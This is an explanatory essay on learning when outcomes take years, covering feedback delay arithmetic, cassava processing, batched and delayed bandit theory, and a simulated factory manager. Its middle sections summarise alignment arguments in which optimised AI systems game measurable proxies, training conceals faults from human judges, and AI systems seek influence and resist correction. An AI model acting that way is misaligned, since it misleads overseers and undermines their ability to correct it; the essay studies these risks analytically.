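# Learning from few feedback cycles when outcomes take years or generations

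## Why slow outcomes leave few chances to learn

People and organisations learn much of what they know by trial and error. They act, see the outcome and adjust what they do, and each round of this is a feedback cycle. The number of cycles they get depends mostly on the feedback delay, which is the time between an action and the outcome that matters. A cook who oversalts the soup knows within a minute. Parents who wonder whether strictness makes for a capable and contented adult wait about twenty years to find out, and by then the child has left home. School systems, pension schemes and constitutions also have long feedback delays.

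Several fields, including medicine, forestry and environmental policy, study their own version of this problem, which now also arises in artificial intelligence. Developers shape AI systems through rapid trial and error, but some effects of those systems, such as those on children who grow up with them, would take years to appear.

### The arithmetic

A simple division gives the number of cycles:

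cycles available = years available ÷ (delay + time to analyse + time to redesign)

The result is rounded down, because an unfinished cycle has not yet taught anyone anything. For a working life of 40 years:

| Delay | Analysis and redesign | Full cycles in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 years | 1 |
| 10 years | 2 years | 3 |
| Two-week web test | within the two weeks | about 1,040 |

The last row describes a company that shows two versions of a web page to different visitors, counts the clicks and keeps the better page. Faster analysis and redesign hardly help when the delay is long. Someone who could do both overnight would get only two cycles in the 20-year case, and the second result would arrive on the day they retired. Speed matters a great deal for the web team, whose 1,040 cycles fall to 520 if it waits another two weeks for a meeting after each test.

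Environmental officials are familiar with lags in both feedback and policy response, which *Time lags in environmental governance*, a review of research on the subject, treats separately. Feedback lags make it hard to tell whether a measure works, especially where the law sets a state to reach rather than a trend as the target. A recovering lake, for example, can miss its target every year for a decade. The review also cites simulations of wetland restoration in which the benefits lost to delay came to between 44 and 53 per cent of the total cost of restoring the land.

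A school system that measures outcomes after 20 years can still enrol a new cohort every year, and from year 20 it will get a new result every year. But 20 cohorts begin, in years 0 to 19, before the first result arrives. Two more start on the old plan while the staff analyse that result and redesign the programme. The first cohort to get the corrected programme enters in year 22, and its outcome appears in year 42, two years after the end of the designer's 40-year career. During that career the designer sees the results of 21 cohorts, all of which started before the programme could be corrected.

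A longer-lived institution has more chances to learn, though fewer than its steady flow of results suggests. Over a century, the school system would collect results from 81 cohorts and could adjust something every year from year 22 onwards. But each adjustment would respond to a programme that began at least two decades earlier, so the system could make at most four successive corrections that each build on the observed result of the one before.

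### Delay, cycles, parallel trials and noise

People who describe feedback as "good" or "poor" often fail to distinguish four quantities: the delay, the number of cycles, the number of parallel trials, and noise. Parallel trials run in the same round, so all their results are in before anyone designs the next set. Noise is variation in outcomes that is unrelated to the action being tested.

Delay, the number of trials and noise can vary separately. A gambler at a slot machine learns the outcome of each pull in seconds and can pull thousands of times, yet the outcomes are so noisy that a whole night may not show which of two machines pays better. A distiller who tries a new kind of cask waits twelve years, but a few experienced tasters can then probably agree on whether it worked. Parents face a 20-year delay, have only a handful of children to learn from, and see a lot of noise, since siblings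 raised in much the same way turn out differently. An education ministry faces the same delay but can observe hundreds of thousands of children. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so observing four times as many children halves the error.

These problems need different remedies. Enrolling more children in the study reduces the noise but not the delay. Running parallel trials of different programmes lets the ministry compare many options in one round and so recover some of what it would have learned from the missing cycles, and mathematicians have worked out how much. An early measure that stands in for the late outcome shortens the wait, provided it tracks that outcome. If the ministry discovers in year 20 that all its programmes shared a mistake, it can't recover those 20 years, however many children it enrolled.

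### Goals that trial and error can reach

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), drew practical advice from this difficulty before he applied it to AI. His *Guesswork, feedback, and impact* (2012), written for people who want to do good in the world, divides a plan into two parts. In the first, people pursue observable goals, making many attempts and improving somewhat each time. In the second, they hope that reaching those goals will have a good effect, which they may never get to check. Christiano advises putting as much of the difficult work as possible into the first part and choosing plans whose second part rests on a simple argument, ideally a direct appeal to historical regularity.

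A charity that teaches reading fits the advice. It can run its lessons hundreds of times and test the pupils at the end of each term. It does not test whether reading at eight leads to a better life at forty, but it can rely on long experience of how literate people fare. The advice is less useful to someone whose whole difficulty lies in the untested part, such as the drafter of a constitution. Even a simple argument can be wrong, though it has fewer steps where a mistake could occur.

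Christiano's later and better-known argument depends on how developers train AI models. The model behind a chatbot, for example, is a very large collection of numbers that convert an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, the model produces an output, a person or an automatic check scores it, and an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, so they need scores that are cheap and quick to produce. Scores that meet this need are called training feedback. A verdict that takes 20 years is too slow to be used this way. Developers can add old records of how other people's decisions turned out to the training data, but these are not verdicts on anything the model itself did.

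In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) starts with goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for the action that would persuade him. Christiano holds that trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Whoever helps him with that has to understand why a course of action would turn out well. They can still use data, but only if they understand what the data imply.

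The next step brings in AI. Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than others, and machine learning widens the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies. People will respond by constructing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about: profit for value to customers, fewer complaints for good policing. For a while the proxies hold. Then the search finds ways to raise the measure without the thing behind it, so that complaints fall because citizens cannot make them or never learn of the failures. People notice, and mend the proxies. Christiano expects the mending itself to become too complicated for human reasoning in the end and to need its own trial and error, again towards something easy to measure. In this first part of the essay there may never be a moment at which everyone recognises a disaster. People really do get richer for some time, and their ability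 to steer the course of events fades gradually. (The second part describes a different failure, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a sudden and destructive breakdown.)

The argument combines two separate difficulties. Some goals are hard to measure because the outcome comes late, and a longer study or a trustworthy early measure would help with those. Other goals are hard to measure at any time. One of Christiano's examples contrasts reported crime with actual crime, and waiting 20 years would not fix that problem because it lies in who does the reporting. Bob's vote involves both difficulties, since the society that Alice helps to create takes years to appear, and Bob will still have to decide whether he likes it. A shortage of feedback cycles therefore explains only part of Christiano's worry.

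Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, found the original story unclear about why people would not notice the trouble and stop, and proposed five obstacles. Organisations that give up a flattering proxy fall behind competitors that keep it. Influential people profit from the systems and lobby regulators. It is unclear whether things are going badly, because the visible figures are improving. Society may come to depend on the systems, and the systems may eventually resist correction. Most of these obstacles lengthen the later terms of the division above. Ambiguity lengthens the time to analyse, and competition and lobbying lengthen the time to redesign, so a harm that appears after 10 years may take another 20 to correct.

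In one of Clarke's examples, a police chief sees that a biased prediction program lowers reported crime but is unfair, and he cannot drop it without hurting the department's figures and his own career. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that lower crime and lower costs with a biased algorithm might, on reflection, be preferable to higher crime with biased officers. Clarke agreed, but added that the choice might entrench the algorithm or set a precedent for others. Shah's objection applies to the whole line of argument, because a goal that people can measure quickly may be a poor stand-in for what they want and still be better than the available alternative.

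### Slow errors and hidden errors

Feedback can also fail when there is no delay. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes several ways this happens. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes ordinary engineering as a loop in which engineers try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until the design works. He argues that if people can handle AI alignment this way, humanity probably survives, so the cases that deserve attention are those in which the loop breaks.

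In one of his examples a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. The developers fix some faults. They also find that a program can fail without displaying a message, and over time the dashboard looks better while customers are worse off. Another of his examples is leaded petrol, which did make engines run more smoothly. Its harm took decades to appear and needed use on a large scale before anyone could observe it, so no laboratory test of the fuel would have caught it. (The example is less clean than Wentworth makes it, since doctors already knew lead as a poison when refiners began to add it. Understanding could have stood in for some of the missing feedback.)

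In both stories people fail to see the problem, but more feedback cycles would have helped the refiners, while they make the software company's problem worse. If the petrol test had taken months instead of decades, refiners would have had more chances to correct the fuel. The software company already has plenty of cycles, and with each round of bonuses its developers learn another way to keep a fault off the dashboard. Slow outcomes can also lead to the software company's problem. An organisation that cannot wait for the result picks something it can count this month and rewards people for it, which gives them a reason to improve the count without improving the result.

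Wentworth compares reinforcement learning from human feedback to the executive's bonus scheme. This common training method uses people's judgements to score an AI's outputs. It rewards whatever looks good to the judge, so it also rewards mistakes that judges habitually miss. For that reason he calls it "uniquely terrible", though he accepts that it will probably fix some problems in the short term. Some readers objected in the comments on his essay that the training both removes and conceals faults, and could still leave people safer if it removes many and conceals few. Their objection seems fair. Someone would have to measure the proportions, because the analogy with the dashboard cannot settle them.

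### Learning across generations

Another objection in the same comments was that societies have already learned to manage slow problems through trial and error across many organisations over long periods, much as evolution works. Badly run companies lose their customers and close, and bad governments lose elections or citizens. The members of a failed organisation then move to healthier ones. On this view, no individual needs to complete a 20-year feedback cycle, because competition eliminates the organisations that do badly.

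Cassava is the best-known case of such inherited knowledge. The root, a staple for more than 800 million people, releases cyanide. *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia* (Quinn, Myrans and Gleadow, 2022) credits Indigenous peoples of the Amazon with the techniques that reduce the poison, including boiling, fermenting and grating. A large dose causes vomiting and dizziness soon after the meal, while long exposure can lead to konzo, a paralysis of the legs. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that no single cook could have discovered the full procedure from its results, because the chronic damage appears so late. He concluded that people must have copied their elders without knowing why.

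Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* questions whether cassava processing shows blind copying, and raises taste as another explanation. The varieties high in cyanide are the bitter ones. If cooks processed the root until it tasted right, they had early feedback at every meal, and the tradition owes less to slow learning than it seems to. The two accounts can both be partly true, since taste could have guided the first steps and copying preserved the rest. Still, cassava is weaker evidence that societies can learn from late outcomes alone than its fame suggests.

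Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago, and farmers in many places there have worked out their own adaptations, yet epidemics of cyanide poisoning still occur, especially where the crop is new. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, a study of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cites evidence of impaired cognition even in children in the affected regions who do not have konzo, and the damage may begin with the first cassava porridge, at about the age of one. In 2009 Australia's regulator set a cyanide limit of 10 parts per million for ready-to-eat cassava chips. It knew from chemistry what to measure, without anyone having to count the sick, which is the kind of understanding that Christiano asks for. When Quinn and colleagues bought chips in Melbourne nine years later, the Australian-made ones averaged 1.0 parts per million, but the imported ones averaged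 95.9, and every imported sample was over the limit.

Wentworth doubts that fields with poor feedback advance much. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) asked whether plenty of fields make progress despite equally stubborn problems. Wentworth answered that most do not. Some find a way round, for example when enough of their customers can recognise a bad product, and the rest stall or "end up 'faking it'". Neither of them counted fields, so these are only impressions. But the exchange does show that the evolutionary objection depends on someone who uses a field's work being able to tell good from bad in time to reject it.

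Learning also requires variety. Suppose 200 separate societies each keep or change a practice in 22-year cycles for 400 years. Each completes 18 cycles, making 3,600 trials in total, and at any moment people can compare their society with neighbours that do things differently. If all 200 instead adopt the same technology within five years, the first 22 years give them only one cycle of nearly identical trials, with few neighbours left for comparison. And if the technology does slow damage, competition will not eliminate the societies that adopted it, because their rivals adopted it too.

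In practice, adoption is never completely uniform. Some countries hold back or set different rules, and some families abstain. If somebody records the differences, late adopters can learn from early ones, but they will be learning about an old version of the product. If the makers replace it every two years, they will have replaced it ten times by the time the first 20-year result comes in.

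## What mathematics says about learning in a few rounds

An education ministry that waits 20 years for results can still test several programmes at once. Mathematicians study this kind of choice as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces several machines, doesn't know which pays best, and has a fixed number of pulls. The player can use each pull to learn about a machine whose payout is uncertain or to earn from the one that looks best so far. A doctor choosing between treatments for a series of patients has the same problem.

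The usual yardstick is regret, the total loss from not having chosen the best option from the start. Suppose one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another 50 per cent. A doctor who gives the weaker one to 300 patients before dropping it has a regret of 30 cures. For T patients the formula is

regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the average result of the best option, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average results of the options that successive patients received.

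A doctor who sees each result before treating the next patient can keep the worst-case regret, the number of cures lost by not always giving the best treatment, to about √(KT) for K treatments and T patients. The square root arises because chance hides any gap in cure rates much smaller than 1/√T, and missing such a gap loses at most T × 1/√T = √T cures. Wider gaps show up early, so they don't lead to many more lost cures. For two treatments and a million patients, the worst case is roughly 1,000 lost cures, or 0.1% of patients.

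### Testing in rounds

Doctors rarely get to work that way. As Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, point out, all clinical trials treat patients in groups, and the data from one group shape the design of the next. American drug law makes this formal with its phases of approval. Elsewhere there may be a pilot, then a full trial, then general use. Perchet and colleagues worked out what a planner can achieve with two options and a handful of rounds. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the answer to any number of options. Their procedure works by elimination:

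1. The planner lists all K options as active, and fixes the number of rounds, M, and the size of each.
2. In every round except the last, the planner gives each active option to the same number of people.
3. When the results come in, the planner averages everything seen so far for each option. Any option that trails the leader by at least √(γ × log(TK) / τ) drops out. Here τ is the number of people who have received each active option, and γ is a setting for how cautious to be.
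4. In the last round everyone gets the surviving option with the best average.

The margin in step 3 is wide at first, when a bad average may be bad luck, and narrows as the number of people per option grows. In one simulation, Gao and colleagues used 50,000 subjects and three options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and two with 0.5, and set γ to 1. The margin is then about 0.11 after 1,000 people per option, 0.1 (the true gap) after about 1,200, and 0.05 after 4,800. Four rounds were enough for the method to come close to the performance of a standard algorithm that updates after every subject.

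In step 4, the planner is right to commit to the leading option even if its lead is tiny, because nobody will ever use the results of the last round. Perchet and colleagues call this going "for broke". For the same reason, M rounds contain only M − 1 full feedback cycles, so two rounds contain one.

### Two options and a million people

Gao and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of this procedure grows as

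√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from logarithmic factors, and that no procedure with round sizes fixed in advance can do better. A planner who sets the size of each round after seeing the last could improve on it by a factor of M² at most, and possibly not at all. The table applies the formula to a million people. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor √K, which for two options is 1.4 in every row, so the figures are orders of magnitude.

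| Rounds | Feedback cycles | Power of T | Regret | People treated by the time each usable set of results arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700, then 139,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600, then 63,000, then 398,000 |
| Unlimited | one per person | 1/2 | 1,000 | every person |

The second row means a first trial of about 10,000 people, followed by one choice for the other 990,000. This size balances two possible losses. In a trial of n people, up to about n may get a much worse option. After the trial, a difference of about 1/√n between the options can still go unnoticed, and choosing the worse one would lose about 1,000,000/√n across the rest of the population. The two losses are equal when n is 10,000. With a trial of 1,000, the later loss could be about 32,000, and with a trial of 100,000, the loss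 during the trial could reach 100,000.

This is a serious objection to the idea that scarce feedback prevents learning. A single cycle reduces the worst case from the whole population to about one per cent of it, and all later cycles together can reduce it by only about 9,000 more people. The web team of the previous section, with its 1,040 cycles in a working life, would have very little advantage over a ministry with three. A larger population doesn't require many more rounds either, because the number needed to match the unlimited learner grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of T. Going from a million people to a trillion adds about one round.

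The result also holds when the best option differs from person to person, as it may among children or patients. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, let the value of each option vary smoothly with a person's characteristics. An almost constant number of updates was still enough to match a learner who updates after each person.

Having few rounds looks worse when one option is clearly better than the others. An unlimited learner finds a clear winner quickly, and its regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret guarantee for B rounds that is larger by a factor of about T^(1/B). For a million people, that factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 32 with four and 10 with six. Matching the unlimited learner takes a number of rounds of the order of log T, or about 14, which would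 take nearly three centuries at 22 years per cycle. The unlimited learner is a very demanding standard, though. With two rounds, a planner who uses the round sizes in the table loses at most about one per cent of the total, whatever the gap between the options.

### Few subjects, and subjects who cannot wait

These results depend on a short list of fixed options, many independent subjects and a stable world. The length of the list matters least. Worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of options, so going from two options to 100 multiplies it by about seven. But regret measures only how far the planner falls short of the best option on the list. If every programme the ministry tests neglects the same thing, the ministry can finish with almost no regret even though it has taught a generation of children badly.

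The number of subjects matters much more. With two rounds the worst-case loss, as a share of everyone affected, is about 1/T^(1/3), so it rises as the population shrinks:

| Subjects | First trial | Loss as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people | 10,000 | 1% |
| 200 countries | 34 | 17% |
| 10 countries | 5 | 46% |
| 1 society | 1 | 100% |

The omitted constants matter more in the lower rows, so those shares are rough. The last row is exact in one sense, because when a country adopts a constitution or changes its currency, the whole country is the first trial. Within that country, only later generations can benefit from the result, though other countries may learn from it if they are similar enough.

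A trial with many people can also provide as little information as a much smaller one. Pupils in one district share teachers, employers and a local economy, so their outcomes rise and fall together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.05, ten districts of 1,000 pupils each provide about as much information as 196 independent pupils, far short of the 10,000 required in the table.

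The two-round plan also assumes that 990,000 people can wait while the first 10,000 are in the test. Patients with a rare, slow disease sometimes can, but children can't, and a ministry has to teach each cohort something before the results arrive. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that in a stable world, delay increases regret by an amount that depends on the largest number of results pending at any time, multiplied by the gap between the options.

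If a country enrols 50,000 children a year and measures outcomes after 20 years, a million results are pending at any moment. If the weaker of two programmes gives five children in a hundred a worse outcome, the wait can lead to up to 50,000 worse outcomes. Over a century the system teaches five million children, and learning without any delay would lead to about 3,000 worse outcomes on the same rough scale. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the wait. That loss doesn't keep growing over the century, but it falls entirely on the first generation.

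*Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies learners who cannot choose to start small because the timetable is set from outside, as when a clinical trial releases data only on irregular review dates. The results depend on the ratio of each round's length to the amount of evidence gathered before it began. If no round is much longer than all the earlier ones put together, the learner does about as well as one who updates constantly. A long round that starts with little evidence leads to large losses, and on suitable worst-case timetables the regret grows with the square root of the largest such ratio. A reform that goes from a pilot of 500 pupils straight to a whole country for 20 years has a very large ratio.

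A study doesn't need to follow everyone for decades. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) considers a learner that can track only a limited number of pending outcomes at once. When every outcome takes equally long and the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, tracking about K/log K outcomes at a time, where K is the number of options, gives the same order of regret as tracking them all. For ten options that is about four, before constants. A sequel, *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026), covers options that vary continuously and delays that the learner doesn't know in advance. Untracked outcomes are lost for good, but a capacity that grows with the logarithm of T is enough when each result also indicates which way to adjust. A ministry could apply this by following a well-chosen sample,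 which would reduce the cost of the study but not the wait for results.

### Designs that build on earlier results

So far the planner has chosen from a fixed list of options. But much of what people learn by trial and error is designs that nobody could have listed at the start, because each design depends on how the previous one turned out.

A combination lock shows the difference between successive and parallel trials. Suppose it has 60 dials with ten digits each, and a display that shows after every attempt how many leading digits are right. One person working along the dials needs at most 600 attempts, made one after another. If a million people try at once and share their results after each round, they can cover every combination of the next six digits in each round, so they need ten rounds. A trillion people could cover twelve digits at a time and would need five. Opening the lock in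 one round would take 10^60 people. Parallel trials help, but halving the number of rounds requires squaring the number of trials per round.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a theorem of this kind. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program takes a series of steps and learns from the rewards, and a deployment here is one round of data collection, whose results the program sees only at the end. The theorem concerns tasks with a horizon length of H steps. Some of them defeat any learner, with a probability of at least 18 per cent, unless the number of deployments exceeds

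(H − 2) / (2 × log_d(NH))

with the logarithm rounded up. N is the number of attempts in each deployment and d measures how many features describe the task. For 1,000 steps, ten features and a million attempts at a time, that makes at least 56 deployments. Multiplying the attempts by another million brings it down only to 34.

Many designs have settings that vary continuously, such as the length of the school day or the age at which lessons start. Finding the best combination is like looking for the lowest point of a valley by measuring the height at chosen spots. With only one setting, running trials in parallel greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) shows that the number of rounds is then proportional to a logarithm of the required precision, divided by log(P + 1) for P trials per round. Narrowing the search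 to one part in a million takes about 20 rounds with one trial per round, and two rounds with 999.

With very many settings that advantage disappears. For valleys with bumps and sharp creases, Liu proved that halving the permitted error multiplies the necessary rounds by 16, and that the number of rounds stays of the same order whether the searcher makes one measurement per round or any number up to a fixed power of the number of settings. Even with exact measurements, which the proof assumes, the searcher doesn't know where to measure next until the previous results are in. Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, had found a similar barrier for creased valleys without bumps. With n settings, a search that makes huge numbers of measurements in parallel converges no faster than one that makes a single measurement per round, as long as there are fewer than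 about n^(1/3) rounds (ten for 1,000 settings).

Smooth valleys are easier to search, because the slope at one point gives some indication of the slope nearby. In *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) found that the best methods for one class of smooth problems need a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, but one round is not enough. Under one of the smoothness conditions, a million noisy measurements spread over enough rounds can shrink the error about 10,000-fold. In a single round, they can shrink it at most about 32-fold with ten settings and less than twofold with 100, again ignoring constant factors.

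*Minimax Bounds on Stochastic Batched Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Ruan and Yun, 2018) covers a broader class of problems with noisy measurements. It proves that about d × log log n rounds are enough to nearly match the fully sequential result, where d is the number of settings and n is the number of measurements per round. With ten settings and a million measurements per round, that is about 26 rounds, whereas four were plenty in the bandit problem.

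These are all worst cases, and real designs may be easier. Choosing between two reading schemes is close to the bandit problem, and one good trial will answer most of the question for a ministry. Designing a whole school system is closer to the lock, since nobody can know what the second stage should teach until pupils have finished the first.

### A world that changes

The ministry's trial also depends on the better programme in year 0 still being the better one in year 20. Esfandiari and colleagues constructed a simple case in which the better option changes. Two options are both worth nothing at first, then at a random moment one of them starts to yield a reward of 1 per person, which continues until the end. A country would face a similar situation if it could teach either of two foreign languages and one suddenly became valuable in trade.

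The planner can't respond to the change until the current round ends. On average the change comes halfway through a round, and for the rest of it a planner who doesn't know which option will improve can expect to have the right one only half the time, so the expected loss is a quarter of a round. Even with B rounds of equal size, the best arrangement, regret is at least T/(4B). For a million people, that is 125,000 with two rounds and 62,500 with four, compared with 10,000 and 1,600 in the stable world. Reducing this minimum to 1,000 would take 250 rounds. So a single change at an unknown time restores most of the value of frequent feedback.

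Delay has a similar effect. Joulani and colleagues found that it adds to regret in a stable world but multiplies it in an adversarial one, where payoffs may follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner. Late results in a stable world are as informative as prompt ones, so the learner catches up once they arrive, but in an adversarial world the conditions they describe may no longer hold. Their method for the adversarial case runs a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each pending result. A delay of 20 steps needs 21 copies, each of which learns from one decision in 21. If the regret of one copy grows with the square root of the number of its decisions, the total regret is √21, or about 4.6, times what it would have been without delay.

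They admitted they could not prove that the multiplication is unavoidable when the learner sees only the result of the option chosen. Later work showed that delay instead adds a separate term to the regret, though that term keeps growing with the number of decisions. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) recounts a proof that, for a constant delay of d steps, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(KT) or √(dT log K), whichever is larger. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, found an algorithm whose regret is of the order of the sum of these two terms.

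If a learner makes a million decisions between two options and each result arrives 10,000 decisions late, the adversarial formula gives about 85,000, with 83,000 of it from the delay. In a stable world, the delay would add at most 10,000. With four million decisions, the adversarial figure doubles, while the delay in a stable world still adds at most 10,000.

The planner does not need to know in advance whether the setting is stable or adversarial. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) presents an algorithm with the best possible guarantee in the adversarial case and, for fixed delays, a nearly optimal one in the stable case. Few real settings are as extreme as the adversarial model, in which the past may not help predict the future. But a longer feedback delay leaves more time for the labour market, the family or classroom technology to change before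 the result arrives.

### Learners that forget

The elimination procedure requires the planner to remember every option's average from one round to the next. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied learners that can keep only W bits between rounds, a bit being one yes-or-no answer. A learner who updates after every result needs only on the order of log T bits, and one with ample memory needs only a few rounds. But a learner limited to W bits needs at least about K/W rounds to keep regret near √(KT), provided that T is large enough.

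Huang and colleagues prove the bound by counting information. In their setup, half of K options are good, but the learner isn't told which. To keep regret low whichever half is good, it must learn something about a fixed share of all the options, which takes a number of bits proportional to K. What it learns in a round can affect later rounds only through the W bits it keeps, so B rounds carry at most about B × W bits forward. B × W must therefore be at least of the order of K.

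With 1,000 options, that means about ten rounds for 100 bits and about 50 for 20 bits. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It keeps the option that has done best so far and a short summary of its results, tests a small block of other options against it, then moves to the next block. It never stores much about the options it has rejected.

This resembles a ministry that records which programme did best in each trial and discards the other results. Twenty years later, its new staff know the current policy, but not which alternatives did nearly as well or in which districts they failed. They have to test the alternatives again, and each test takes another 20 years. The theorem is about algorithms and doesn't establish anything about ministries, which can keep archives at little cost and whose staff may know things that were never written down. But when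 feedback takes that long, an institution outlives the careers of the people who designed its trials, so it depends on its records more than a web team does.

### What a few successes can prove

Regret adds up losses as if later gains could make up for them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and in effect try everything. They study a learner that can make irreparable mistakes but can consult a mentor who knows what is safe. In general, the learner must either keep asking or face almost certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is learnable in the ordinary way, the learner can ask less and less often, and its regret also tends towards zero over time. When outcomes take generations, such a mentor is hard to find, because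 few people have seen such outcomes.

People often rely on a record of success instead. They say that a kind of institution has worked every time, when "every time" may be three times. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent level:

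upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

For more than about ten successes, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of successes. It is the highest failure rate the record can't exclude, not an estimate of the true rate. After three successes the true failure rate may well be close to zero, but the record alone can't exclude a rate of 60 per cent. A school system that makes four corrections in a century, all of them successful, can't exclude a failure rate of one in two from that evidence alone.

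Getting 59 successes one after another, in 22-year cycles, would take about 1,300 years. The ministry could instead open 59 schools in the same year and have its answer after 20 years. But the schools count as 59 trials in the formula only if they succeed or fail independently, and schools that open together under one ministry go through the same recessions and use the same textbooks. If a fault in the textbooks shows only in a recession and none occurs in those 20 years, the 59 successes won't reveal it.

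## How people learn and forecast when results come late

The planners in those theorems know how long each result takes and which action produced it, but people usually have to work out both for themselves. If a factory's output falls this month, the drop may be due to last week's staffing or to maintenance skipped a year ago, and the manager can't tell which from the output figure alone.

### A simulated factory manager

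Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, tested four learning rules on a deliberately easy version of the manager's problem. An earlier conference version of their work, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, gives the model in detail. A manager divides 100 hours of staff time among three activities, which in the factory example could be process improvement (I), production (P) and maintenance (M). Output follows the formula

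output = I^(1/2) × P^(1/3) × M^(1/6)

The best split is 50, 33 and 17 hours, which gives an output of 36.4. This is the only peak and it never moves, so a manager who keeps making changes that raise output will reach it. Each simulation starts from a random split and lasts 240 periods, or 20 years if a period is a month.

One of the four rules works by correlation:

1. The manager keeps a score for each activity and divides the hours in proportion to the scores.
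2. She varies the split a little at random and stays with each variation for a few months.
3. She pairs each month's output with the split she believes produced it. If she thinks improvement work takes three months to pay off, she pairs June's output with March's improvement hours.
4. She calculates how closely recent changes in each activity went with changes in output. She raises the score of an activity that rose and fell with output, and lowers the score of one that moved the opposite way. At the standard settings, a correlation of 0.5 raises a score by about 1 per cent a month.
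5. When her variations stop producing improvements, she experiments less and settles.

Suppose improvement work takes 12 months to affect output, but the manager thinks it works at once. She starts with the best split of hours and moves 10 hours from improvement to the other two activities. Output rises from 36.4 to 39.8 because the factory is still benefiting from last year's improvement work. A year later it falls to 35.6, 2 per cent below where she began. By then she has seen months of evidence that less improvement work means more output, and has probably cut it again, so she attributes the fall to whatever she is doing at the time.

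The other three rules differ in how much the manager knows and remembers. The last column of the table comes from 3,000 simulations in which the true delay and the manager's estimate of it each varied between 0 and 16 periods.

| Rule | What the manager does | Output without delay, as a share of the best | Periods to settle | Loss per period of error about the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Fits the correct formula to all past data | 99.7% | 41 | 2.6 points |
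| Correlation | Follows recent correlations | 99.8% | 58 | 1.8 points |
| Myopic search | Tries nearby splits and keeps improvements | 97.4% | 86 | 1.2 points |
| Reinforcement | Gives more time to whatever went with high output | 93.8% | 52 | 0.7 points |

A manager who picks a split at random and never changes it gets 74.5 per cent of the best output on average. If the manager assumes that improvement work pays off at once, all four rules do worse than that when the real delay is long enough. Even a manager who knows the right formula fails, because she puts the wrong pairs of numbers into it.

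Many of these managers also reach a split from which every small change seems to make things worse, conclude that it is the best one, and stop experimenting. They can't tell from the output figures how much better they could have done.

The manager fails because she credits results to the wrong actions, and a shortage of feedback cycles has little to do with it. More cycles of the same kind would make her more confident without correcting the error. With a 12-month delay, she has time for about 20 full cycles in 240 months, whereas a school system that waits 20 years for its results and takes two more to act on them gets four in a century.

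In Rahmandad and colleagues' model, the manager never revises her assumption about the delay. They acknowledge the objection that a sensible manager would check it, but reply that estimating a delay takes a lot of data (economists needed decades to agree on the delay in capital investment) and that a manager who believes she has found the best split has no reason to check.

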